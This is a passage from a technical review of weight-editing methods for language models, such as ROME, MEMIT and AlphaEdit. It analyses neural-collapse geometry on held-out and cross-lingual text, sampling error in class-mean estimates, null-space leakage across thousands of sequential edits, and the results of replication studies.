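ROME works whether or not the middle layers align with the head, because it searches for the new value $v_*$ by running the rest of the model and adjusting the value until the model gives the desired answer. The search therefore accounts for the later layers. A projection like POUR's has no such step. Moving it to layer 5 would require class means from that layer, because the head's rows point in different directions from those means. Its proof would also no longer apply, because it relies on the logits being a linear function of the features, and 27 more layers of attention and MLPs separate layer 5 from the logits.

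An edit cannot change the model's predictions for a text if it leaves the edited matrix's output exactly the same for every key in that text, because all later layers then receive the same inputs. This holds for any architecture, with or without neural collapse. If the outputs change even slightly, later layers may shrink or amplify the difference, and neither separability nor the size of the change at the edited layer determines which happens.

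## Whether the geometry carries over to held-out text

An editor computes class means, keys and protected directions from one sample of text, but users run the edited model on other text. A proof about the sample applies to the other text only if the geometry is the same there. In image classifiers, the geometry often differs because features that have collapsed on the training images stay spread out on new ones.

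### Collapse on training data and on test data

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, pointed out that most experiments and theorems on collapse concern only training data. They defined three kinds of collapse, all of which describe where features end up if training continues indefinitely:

- Train collapse: all training examples of a class converge to the same point.
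- Weak test collapse: every new example converges to one of the class points, though possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: every new example converges to the point of its most likely class.

Suppose we use POUR to remove the class "dog" from a network that otherwise meets the theorem's conditions. Under strong test collapse, the projection would send new pictures of dogs to the origin. Under weak test collapse, it would send only the dog pictures that the network had recognized to the origin, and a dog picture that had landed on the cat point would still be classified as a cat. If only the training images have collapsed, the theorem does not cover new pictures.

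Hui and colleagues argue that strong test collapse is unattainable because their definition requires collapse for training sets of every size. Even a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as accurately as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, for example if extra layers replace the features with the network's final decision.

Neither kind of test collapse appeared in their experiments. They trained several types of image classifier on five standard datasets until the training error was zero and the loss was close to zero. Within-class variance on the training images often fell to almost nothing, though not on every dataset. On the test images it remained substantial in every case. The test measure was lenient because it used the spread around class means computed from the test images themselves. Someone editing weights has to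 use means from other data, which can only increase the average squared distance to the mean.

Training and test variance can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues enlarged a CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test variance fell but training variance rose. Part of the rise comes from stopping training after a finite time, since they expect training variance to reach zero eventually for any number of images. Still, ranking these networks by collapse on their training images would have favored the ones with the highest variance on new images.

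Full collapse on new data would also erase useful distinctions. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of picture into "animals" and "objects", with five kinds in each, and its features collapse to two points. No classifier that uses those features can then name the right kind more than 20% of the time. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training networks on two broad classes, saving copies along the way, and fine-tuning each copy to recognize the original eight or ten classes. Copies whose training features had collapsed further reached lower accuracy. A language model's features have to support far more distinctions than any single set of labels describes, so complete collapse would be undesirable for weight editing too.

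Later work has refined these findings without overturning them:

- The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that a network could reach weak test collapse while misclassifying every test image. It concludes that whether test features collapse depends entirely on the data.
- *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, for classes that linear rules can separate, a two-stage training procedure gives both approximate NC1 and a test error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples. Low test error does not require tight test features, however, and ambiguous contexts break the assumption of separable classes.
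- *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) distinguishes within-class variance over the whole population from variance in the training sample. It ties the population variance to grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

Measuring collapse only on training data remains common. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), for example, evaluates all its measures on the training set.

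Most large language models train on each passage only once or a few times. Hui and colleagues note that a network trained for less than one pass shows no train collapse, because it trains too briefly to fit its training set. Its features should be about equally spread on training text and on new text from the same source. A gap between the two is more likely when a developer fine-tunes a model for many passes on a few labels. POUR's proof is also most likely to apply to a language model in that setting, so checking only training examples would be most misleading there.

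### Language models on unseen text

Wu and Papyan tested only one collapse property, nearest-mean agreement, on unseen stories. Agreement was far above chance, so class means from the training stories remained useful on new ones. This is an easy test, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the stories using the same small vocabulary. Agreement also doesn't measure how far the new features lie from the means. Because the pretraining data for production models is vast and sometimes obscure, Wu and Papyan suggest measuring collapse on a small test set instead.

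Abrahao used both the training and validation splits of WikiText-103, but a given model may have been pretrained on both or neither. Pythia's pretraining data, the public Pile dataset, includes Wikipedia, so it may contain text from both splits. GPT-2's developers excluded Wikipedia pages, although its training data may include passages that other sites copied from them. Apart from GPT-2 XL, the two families have nearly the same range of within-token shares, so high within-token variance doesn't seem to depend on whether the model was trained on the text.

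Abrahao also repeated the analysis with the same token categories on a sample of the Pile, which mixes many kinds of writing. The within-token share was 83–87% and the between-category share was 6–10%, both within a few points of the WikiText values. Identity dispersion still correlated with conditional information in all 12 combinations of models and finer categories, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.73 on WikiText.

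This check shows that the variance split holds when the subject matter and style change. It is weaker evidence about unseen text, because two of the four models are Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. It also compares amounts of variance, not the positions of the class means. Anyone editing weights would need to compare the means directly, because every mean could move on the new corpus while the variance shares stayed the same, and a formula that used the old means would then project out the wrong directions.

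A larger sample can change the results because it includes rarer tokens. In Abrahao's larger sample of about 25,000 tokens, the variance shares were almost unchanged, but the CDNV of the categories rose in all eight models, by 27% to 94%. The shares depend mostly on common tokens, which both samples contain. The CDNV may have risen partly because Abrahao formed new categories for the larger sample.

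### Other wordings and other languages

For a fact edit, held-out text includes every other way of stating the fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and measured how well edits made in English carry over to the same facts in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

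With ROME, the calculation is short. Let $k_1$ be the subject's key in English and $k_2$ its key in the other language. Let $r_1$ be the change that the English edit makes to the output for $k_1$, and $r_2$ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would make for $k_2$. After the English edit, the output for $k_2$ changes by $\alpha r_1$, where

$$\alpha=\frac{k_1^\top S^{-1}k_2}{k_1^\top S^{-1}k_1}.$$

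This is the edit strength from the example with the two landmarks. The remaining gap is $r_2-\alpha r_1$. If we split $r_2$ into $\gamma r_1$ and a part $r_\perp$ perpendicular to $r_1$, then

$$\frac{\|r_2-\alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\|r_\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

The best possible strength is therefore $\gamma$, and no strength can supply the perpendicular part. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were:

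| Language | Edit strength $\alpha$ | Best strength $\gamma$ | Perpendicular part $\|r_\perp\|/\|r_1\|$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 |

Putting these averages into the formula gives a rough estimate that the English edit removes about 15% of the squared gap for German, 4% for Chinese and 1% for Hindi and Urdu. The perpendicular part accounts for 93–96% of what remains.

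Verma and colleagues then fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 so that translations of the same fact would have similar hidden states. Edit strength rose to between 0.52 and 0.86, but the perpendicular part stayed large and grew for Hindi and Urdu. The new strengths were also above the best value in all four languages (0.86 against 0.49 for German), so by the formula the better-matched keys made the first term worse.

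An edit with a large perpendicular part may still succeed, because an iterative search finds each target value and several different values may produce the same answer. Verma and colleagues compared the size of the gap with how much worse an English edit worked than one made in the target language, and found rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.22. The success rates are also hard to interpret, since ROME's English edits on one dataset succeeded in 51% of cases when tested in English but 73% when tested in German.

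Much of the mismatch exists within a single language. For 21 facts, the researchers compared an English prompt with a paraphrase, with translations, and with a reversed version, as in "The capital of X is Y" and "Y is the capital of X":

| Other form of the fact | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.72 |
| English, reversed | 0.83 |
| German | 0.83 |
| Urdu | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.94 |
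| Chinese | 1.03 |

Reversing the English sentence thus changed the required edit about as much as translating it into German.

Choosing a better layer helped only a little. For 82 facts, Verma and colleagues picked the best of seven layers for each fact and language. This choice used information from the target language that an editor working only in English would not have, yet the perpendicular part still averaged 0.77 to 0.80. They also tried to predict $r_2$ from $r_1$ by fitting three kinds of model to 60% of the facts and testing them on the rest. The best predictor explained at most 3.6% of the variance in $r_2$ at layer 20. A predictor that also used the other language's key might do better.

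Editing many facts together adds interference. In batches of 50 MEMIT edits, each key in the other language receives some of its own fact's edit and some of the other 49. Verma and colleagues divided the overall size of the unwanted contributions by that of the wanted ones. If all contributions were equally strong, this ratio would be $\sqrt{49}=7$. It was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu, so in Hindi and Urdu a typical edit to an unrelated fact affected the key more than the right edit did.

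Protected directions may not carry over between languages either. Verma and colleagues estimated the spread of keys in each language from translations of the same Wikipedia articles, which kept the content constant. In Llama, the directions that English keys use least were more than 75 degrees from those that keys in distant languages use least. An edit confined to directions that English barely uses could therefore disturb the model's output on Hindi text. But sampling error can also tilt these directions, so the angle needs to be compared with the angle between two separate samples of English.

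### How much error comes from the sample

Let $\hat\mu$ be a class mean estimated from $N$ independent examples, and $\mu$ the true mean. Then

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\mu-\mu\|^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

so four times as many examples halve the typical distance between them. The expected squared distance of a new example from $\hat\mu$ is $\sigma^2(1+1/N)$. For the examples in the sample it is only $\sigma^2(1-1/N)$, because they helped determine the mean. With five examples, new text looks 50% more spread out than the sample even if the geometry is identical. With 50 examples the difference is 4%. Only a larger gap suggests that the class is looser on new text.

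Projection depends on the direction of the class mean. Let $m$ be the distance from the global mean to the true class mean. If the error is spread over many dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to the true direction, and the squared cosine between the true and estimated directions is about

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(Nm^2)} .$$

In a model with 84% of its variance within tokens, $\sigma^2$ is about 5.25 times $m^2$ for a typical token:

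| Examples | Cosine with true direction | Length of true mean left after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.9995 | 3% |

Abrahao's minimum of 50 occurrences is reasonable for variance shares summed over hundreds of tokens, but too low for projecting out a single token's mean. Rare tokens require very large samples. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the rarest token in a vocabulary of 128,000 appears 500 times only in a text of about 800 million tokens.

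These figures are for independent examples, but occurrences of a token in the same document tend to have similar contexts. If each document supplies $b$ occurrences whose features have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ occurrences are equivalent to only $N/(1+(b-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, with a correlation of 0.3, ten occurrences from each of five documents are equivalent to about 14 independent occurrences.

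More examples improve the estimate of a class mean but cannot separate overlapping classes. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) bounds the error of a nearest-mean classifier that estimates each mean from $m$ examples. The bound's terms for total spread shrink at least as fast as $1/m$, but a term for the variance along the line between two class means remains however large $m$ is.

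Estimating protected directions takes more data than estimating a mean. Verma and colleagues used about 400,000 tokens for keys with 14,336 dimensions, or 28 tokens per dimension. Even if the keys were independent and varied equally in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances would range from about 0.66 to 1.41 times the true value. The real errors are probably larger, because the tokens came from only 1,134 documents. An editor who protects existing keys by choosing the directions with the lowest estimated variance will therefore choose some that looked empty only by chance, and new keys will have larger components there. With fewer keys than dimensions, some directions are always empty in the sample. 10,000 keys of this size leave at least 4,336 directions empty, even if other text uses all of them.

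### Dividing the data

A sampling procedure for testing whether the geometry holds on new text could run as follows.

1. Divide the text by document, not by token, and remove near-duplicates that fall in different parts. For fact edits, divide by fact, and set aside some wordings of each edited fact for testing.
2. Use an estimation set for class means, covariances and the edit itself. Split it into halves $A$ and $B$ to measure the distance between two classes. The inner product $(\hat\mu_c^A-\hat\mu_{c'}^A)\cdot(\hat\mu_c^B-\hat\mu_{c'}^B)$ equals the true squared distance on average, because the errors in the two halves are independent. This avoids the overestimate that comes from using the same examples twice.
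3. Use a separate selection set to choose the layer, the token categories and the number of protected directions.
4. Keep a test set for the final measurements: the spread of new features around the old means, agreement with the nearest-mean rule, and the size of new keys' components in the protected directions.
5. Repeat the test on the kinds of text, wordings and languages that the edited model will meet. Include text written after the model's training data ends, because public benchmarks may have been part of that data.

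The editor can estimate how far a class mean has moved between the estimation text, $A$, and the new text, $B$, from the squared distance between its two sample means. Sampling error inflates this squared distance, as it does the one between the means of two classes, so the editor subtracts $\sigma_A^2/N_A+\sigma_B^2/N_B$. If the result is comparable to the squared distance between the class mean and the global mean, the editor needs to re-estimate the class mean from text like the new text.

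## Editing facts in a null space: the promise and the measured leakage

Fact editing requires that the keys of the preserved facts leave some directions unoccupied and that the new fact's key have a sizable component in those directions. The edit can then use those directions to change the output for the new subject while keeping the output for every old key the same. This geometric condition is related to neural collapse, but it does not require classes to collapse.

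Neural collapse would make it easier to find a null space for edits. In Llama-3-8B, the keys have 14,336 dimensions. If each subject had the same key in every sentence, a thousand preserved subjects would occupy at most 1,000 dimensions and leave at least 13,336 free. Without collapse, each subject's keys can spread across all the dimensions.

### The least-squares update

MEMIT accepts some change to the preserved outputs and tries to keep it small. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts, $V_1$ their desired values, and $R=V_1-WK_1$ the change that the edit has to make. Let $K_0$ hold $n$ preserved keys. MEMIT looks for the weight change $D$ that minimizes

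$$\|DK_1-R\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\|DK_0\|^2 .$$

The first term is the shortfall on the new facts. The second is the average squared change in the preserved outputs, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(DK_1-R)K_1^\top+\lambda DS=0$, where $S=K_0K_0^\top/n$, and therefore

$$D=RK_1^\top\,(\lambda S+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Meng and colleagues typically set $\lambda$ to 15,000, which treats the layer as though it stored 15,000 keys.

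The main difference from ROME, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, is that ROME makes the new fact exact. For a single fact with key $k$, MEMIT's weight change equals ROME's multiplied by

$$\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad s=\frac{k^\top S^{-1}k}{\lambda}.$$

MEMIT therefore makes only part of the requested change. The fraction it makes is close to 1 when the new key has a large component in directions that the preserved keys rarely use.

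MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. If it edits layers 4 to 8, layer 4 supplies a fifth of the required change, layer 5 a quarter of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each layer it recomputes the new facts' keys, because editing one layer changes the inputs to the next.

The trade-off becomes harder with sequential edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J up to 2,000 times, one fact at a time, and found that performance on neighboring facts declined continuously. However, ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

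### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty on preserved outputs with a constraint. Let $P$ be the projector onto the null space of the preserved keys, so that $PK_0=0$. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes of the form $D=\Delta P$, and for any such change

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0+\Delta(PK_0)=WK_0 .$$

The preserved outputs stay exactly the same, however large $\Delta$ is and however many edits use the same $P$.

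To find $P$, Fang and colleagues work with $S$, which is much smaller than $K_0$ and has the same null space. If $x^\top Sx=0$, then $\|K_0^\top x\|^2=0$, so $x$ is perpendicular to every preserved key. The eigenvectors of $S$ with eigenvalue zero therefore span the free directions. Within them, AlphaEdit minimizes

$$\|DK_1-R\|^2+\|DK_p\|^2+\eta\|D\|^2,\qquad D=\Delta P,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term protects those edits, and the third (a ridge penalty) discourages large weight changes. The solution is

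$$D=RK_1^\top P\,(K_1K_1^\top P+K_pK_p^\top P+\eta I)^{-1}.$$

For the first fact, this simplifies to $D=r(Pk)^\top/(\|Pk\|^2+\eta)$, where $r$ is the requested change in the output. The edit changes the output for the new key by a fraction $\|Pk\|^2/(\|Pk\|^2+\eta)$ of $r$. If the new key lies entirely in directions that the old keys occupy, $Pk=0$ and AlphaEdit cannot make the edit.

### No direction is quite empty

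Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $S$ usually has full rank. Every eigenvalue is then positive, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. If AlphaEdit used this null space, its guarantee would still hold, but it couldn't make any edits.

In practice, editors treat a direction as empty when its eigenvalue falls below a cutoff. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01, while Liu and colleagues use 0.02. Because of the cutoff, $PK_0$ is small but not zero, and each edit changes the preserved outputs by $DK_0$, which is called leakage. Leakage at layer 4 also alters the keys that preserved text produces at layer 5, so the layer 5 projector, which comes from the original model, no longer matches those keys exactly.

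A layer with three directions shows how leakage arises. Suppose the average squared components of the preserved keys along these directions are 4, 0.01 and 0.0001. With a cutoff of 0.02, AlphaEdit treats the last two as empty. Let the new key be (2, 1, 1), and leave out the ridge penalty. The projected key is (0, 1, 1), so the edit adds

$$0\,x_1+0.5\,x_2+0.5\,x_3$$

times the requested change to the output for any key $x$. For the new key this factor is 1, as intended. For preserved keys, its typical size (root mean square) is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.0101}\approx0.05$. Each edit therefore changes a typical preserved output by 5% of the change it makes to its target.

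ROME's formula divides the components of the new key by 4, 0.01 and 0.0001 before rescaling, so it relies almost entirely on the emptiest direction:

| | AlphaEdit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Factors on the three directions | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00005, 0.0099, 0.99 |
| Leakage from one edit | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After 2,000 edits with unrelated leaks | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| After 2,000 edits with identical leaks | 100 | 20 |
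| Leakage from one edit if direction 3 averages 0.01 on new text | 0.07 | 0.10 |

If the leaks are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit has still changed a typical preserved output by more than twice as much as a single edit changes its target. If the leaks are all in the same direction, the total is 100 times the change a single edit makes to its target.

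ROME leaks less on the sampled keys because it minimizes leakage over all exact edits, and the projected edit is one of them. Projection can match ROME only if the sampled keys have no component in the null space. In the last row of the table, ROME leaks more than projection because it relies on a direction in which the sampled keys had almost no component but keys from new text have a larger one.

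### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues measured $\|DK_0\|$ over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. Under AlphaEdit, it grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded MEMIT's, both with and without the term for earlier edits.

That term, which makes an update history-aware, still matters a great deal. When two subjects have similar keys, leaving out the term means that the second edit also changes the output for the first subject, and weight changes build up along the direction that the keys share. The term shifts the second edit away from that direction. Liu and colleagues prove that this reduces the total weight change, provided that no two edits' weight changes point against each other. A smaller total generally means less leakage, although leakage also depends on the direction of the change.

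The benefit comes from protecting the actual past keys, not just from making smaller changes. Liu and colleagues also tried doubling $\lambda$, replacing the past keys with those of random subjects, and deleting small entries from each update. All three limited the growth somewhat but notably reduced edit success.

The paper's own method, BetaEdit, keeps the projector but restores MEMIT's penalty on preserved outputs. It also recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to exclude directions used by past edits. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits (deliberately false facts) for which the new answer was the model's top choice after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits. All three methods made one edit at a time and used the history term.

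| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 → 87.1 → 0 | 97.3 → 0 → 0 | 96.8 → 89.0 → 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 → 85.3 → 0 | 98.5 → 0 → 0 | 98.0 → 90.3 → 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 97.8 → 74.5 → 27.2 | 98.9 → 95.9 → 82.6 | 98.8 → 96.6 → 86.0 |

On Llama, removing either change reduced BetaEdit's success rate after 5,000 edits to zero. Controlling leakage this way still does not restore AlphaEdit's guarantee. Llama's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits with BetaEdit.

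AlphaEdit's failures also depend on the model and the facts being edited. It kept working through more edits than MEMIT on GPT-J, and it still succeeded in 84.2% of cases after 5,000 edits to Llama on ZsRE, a set of question-and-answer facts.

### How well AlphaEdit works

At moderate scale, AlphaEdit is one of the most successful editors. When Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026, *FisherEdit*) made about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of them and MEMIT on 48.0%.

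MEMIT's 48% is probably close to chance, rather than a sign that about half its edits worked. This test counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The unedited Llama passes only about 8% of the time because it nearly always ranks the old answer higher, while a model that ranks the two at random passes about half the time. MEMIT's other scores were also near 50%, at 47.6% on rephrased questions and 52.5% on neighboring facts. The repeated edits had apparently broken the model, whereas AlphaEdit kept it working.

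The gap between AlphaEdit and MEMIT depends on the model and the procedure. After 2,000 edits to GPT-J, Fang and colleagues found 99.75% for AlphaEdit and 98.55% for MEMIT. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of batch editing, reports 98.9% for AlphaEdit and 94.6% for MEMIT after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. In that test, MEMIT preserved neighboring facts better, scoring 88.3% to AlphaEdit's 67.3%.

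### What keeps the edited model stable

Yang and colleagues asked how much of AlphaEdit's success comes from the projection. On Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default cutoff of 0.02. The projector therefore removes well under 1% of the 14,336 dimensions and is almost the identity matrix. The small number of directions also suggests that the software applies the cutoff to an average over keys, as in the three-direction example, because far more directions would exceed it if the software used the sum over 100,000 keys.

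A projector that removes few directions can still be important if the preserved keys are concentrated in them. In the three-direction example, the projector removes only one direction, but without it the leakage would rise from 0.05 to 0.67. Yang and colleagues therefore ran AlphaEdit with the projector disabled and everything else unchanged. Across most of the range of ridge penalties, scores on edited facts, rephrased questions and neighboring facts barely changed, but the comparison did not measure leakage on the preserved keys.

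They also lowered the cutoff so that the projector removed more directions. Neighboring facts were then preserved better, but fewer edits succeeded and fewer carried over to rephrased questions. The removed directions evidently contained parts of the new keys as well as the old ones, so there was no large free space for a stricter projector to isolate.

The ridge penalty $\eta$ had a much larger effect. At $10^{-5}$, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated, and the edited model failed. At $10^{-3}$ or above, they stayed bounded. The one-fact formula suggests why. The size of the weight change is

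$$\|D\|=\frac{\|r\|\,\|Pk\|}{\|Pk\|^2+\eta}\le\frac{\|r\|}{2\sqrt{\eta}} .$$

The weight change can be at most half the size of the requested output change when the penalty $\eta$ is 1, but up to 158 times as large when $\eta=10^{-5}$. Once the penalty was strong enough, its exact value had little effect on AlphaEdit's average score, which changed by less than two points on each of three models for $\eta$ between $10^{-3}$ and 1.

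When Fang and colleagues added the projection to three other editors, editing scores rose by an average of 28%. This shows that projection can help methods with different safeguards, but Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about AlphaEdit itself, because they removed its projector while holding the ridge penalty fixed.

AlphaEdit's proof does not explain most of its success at this scale, because the proof relies on an exact null space that does not exist, and the approximate one makes little difference to the scores. The method works mainly because it limits the size of each change, and the history term protects earlier edits.

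### Penalizing changes to sensitive weights

If limiting the size of the change does most of the work, a better penalty might take into account which weights the model is sensitive to. Yang and colleagues derive one by measuring the damage as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit:

$$L(D)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{W+D}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

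With no edit, the divergence is zero. Since it can never be negative, zero is its minimum, so its gradient there is zero too. For small changes, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

$$L(D)\approx\tfrac12\,u^\top Fu\approx\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}D_{ij}^2 .$$

Here $u$ lists all the entries of $D$, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions respond to each weight and each pair of weights. One MLP output matrix in Llama-3-8B has nearly 59 million weights, so storing a value for every pair is impossible. The second approximation keeps one value $F_{ij}$ per weight and ignores interactions between weights. If two weights have values of 1 and 0.01 in this approximation, it gives about 0.005 nats for changing the first weight by 0.1 and 0.00005 nats for changing the second by the same amount.

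FisherEdit estimates each value by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over 1,000 exam questions. It then drops the projector and penalizes $\sum F_{ij}D_{ij}^2$ instead of $\|D\|^2$. The result is still a closed-form edit, with a separate formula for each row of $D$:

$$\delta_i=e_iK_1^\top\big(K_1K_1^\top+K_pK_p^\top+\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(f_i)\big)^{-1},$$

where $\delta_i$, $e_i$ and $f_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $D$, $R$ and the table of Fisher values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

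The argument does not require empty directions, but it covers only small changes, and thousands of edits may add up to a large one. The estimated sensitivities did remain fairly stable. When Yang and colleagues re-estimated them after 1,000 edits, the rank correlations with the original values were between 0.86 and 0.90.

FisherEdit improved modestly on AlphaEdit. Over three orderings of the edits to Llama-3-8B, its success rate on rephrased questions averaged 92.7%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaEdit. On neighboring facts, the two methods were practically equal, at 73.9% and 73.8%. The evidence of preservation is better on ordinary text. With FisherEdit, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. It rose more with AlphaEdit.

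### Replicating AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", ran the official code on the original three models and then extended the tests to more edits and newer models. They closely reproduced the original results for edit success, rephrased questions and neighboring facts at 2,000 edits. Beyond that, edit success on CounterFact fell sharply:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
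|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

As in the comparison with MEMIT, scores near 50% suggest that the model can no longer distinguish the old answer from the new one. For Llama-3-8B, this agrees with the score of zero that Liu and colleagues found after 5,000 edits using a stricter test. The GPT-J result is doubtful because Liu and colleagues found 95.9% after the same number of edits, and a broken model would be unlikely to recover to 97.8% after 5,000 more. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an error in the evaluation.

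Other abilities declined as well. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits.

On newer models, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of edits to Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% of edits to Gemma-2-2B. Gemma normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this rescales the edit. The edited matrix can satisfy AlphaEdit's equation exactly and the result can still be wrong after normalization. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the evaluation's results for that model were nearly random even before any edits, so the failure is weak evidence about the projection.

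The edited models also produced incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, where the probability-based scores were high. An apparent bug in the text-generation code was partly responsible. Replacing that code improved the unedited models' output, but the edited models' output remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a remaining software error caused this.

### Other choices of null space

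AlphaEdit computes its projector $P$ once, so the directions it treats as free include ones that earlier edits have already used. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, found that $\|PK_p\|$, the size of the part of past edits' keys that lies in the supposedly free space, grows steadily under AlphaEdit. EvoEdit removes those directions after each batch. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span $PK_1$, the next projector is $P-QQ^\top$.

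Lyu and colleagues prove that, without a cutoff, this projector removes exactly the directions that the preserved and edited keys span. But if the preserved keys already span every direction, the projector without a cutoff starts at $P=0$ and no edits are possible. With a cutoff, they prove only a bound on the error.

Each independent edit also uses up a direction. If a new key is spread evenly over 14,336 dimensions, removing 10,000 of them leaves about 30% of its squared length, so an exact edit requires a weight change about 1.8 times as large as before any were removed.

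*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) uses the null space of the weight matrix $W$ instead of the null space of the keys. This space always exists because $W$ maps 14,336 dimensions to 4,096, so it sends at least 10,240 independent directions to zero. An editor can compute it from the weights alone, without the roughly 56 hours of GPU time that Eskandar and colleagues needed to collect statistics on the keys for Llama-3-8B.

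Their theorem does not guarantee preservation, though. It states that any direction absent from all the keys during training lies in the null space of $W$, whereas preservation requires the converse, that any direction in the null space is absent from the keys. For example, let $W=(1,0)$ and let an old key be $(1,1)$, so the output is 1. The direction $(0,1)$ is in the null space of $W$, but adding it to $W$ changes the output to 2, because the old key has a component in that direction.

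LOKI improved average accuracy by up to 14% over existing methods in tests by Eskandar and colleagues. Besides using a null space, it chooses different layers for each fact and trains the weights by gradient descent, so the tests do not show how much of the improvement comes from the null space.

### Entangled keys

Even with plenty of free directions, edits interfere with one another if their new keys are similar. Suppose we edit two facts together and their projected keys have length 1 and cosine $c$. With a ridge penalty $\eta$ and no earlier edits, AlphaEdit's formula gives the part of the change that both facts share a strength of $(1+c)/(1+c+\eta)$, and the part in which they differ a strength of $(1-c)/(1-c+\eta)$. With $\eta=0.1$:

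| Cosine between keys | Strength of the shared part | Strength of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 9% |

If two edits have nearly identical keys, but one should produce "Tokyo" and the other "Berlin", the layer writes almost the same mixture of the two values for both subjects. Reducing the ridge penalty would separate them better but would require larger weight changes.

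The choice of token determines much of this overlap. Editing methods normally take the key from the last token of the subject's name, where Meng and colleagues found that ROME works best. Liu and colleagues tried the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". With those keys, history-aware editing on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 54.7% of facts after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% with keys from the subject. After 2,000 edits, success fell to 0% with prompt keys but was still 95.6% with subject keys. Several edits about the same subject cause a similar problem, because their keys are nearly the same.

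Edits to different subjects can also interfere when their sentences are alike. Yu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B with 100 facts at a time, all of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]". MEMIT succeeded on 71% of the French versions, 64% of the Chinese versions and 56% of a mixture, compared with 86% of randomly chosen facts. AlphaEdit's success rates fell similarly. The comparison does not establish that similar keys caused the drop, because the random facts came from a different dataset and the desired values may have overlapped too.

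The proposed remedy estimates the directions that similarly worded sentences share and removes them from each requested change. A small trained network then applies the result to the hidden states, so this is not a closed-form edit. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the method succeeded on 94.2% of facts, compared with 87.4% for AlphaEdit, but scored slightly lower on unrelated facts (29.9% against 32.0%).

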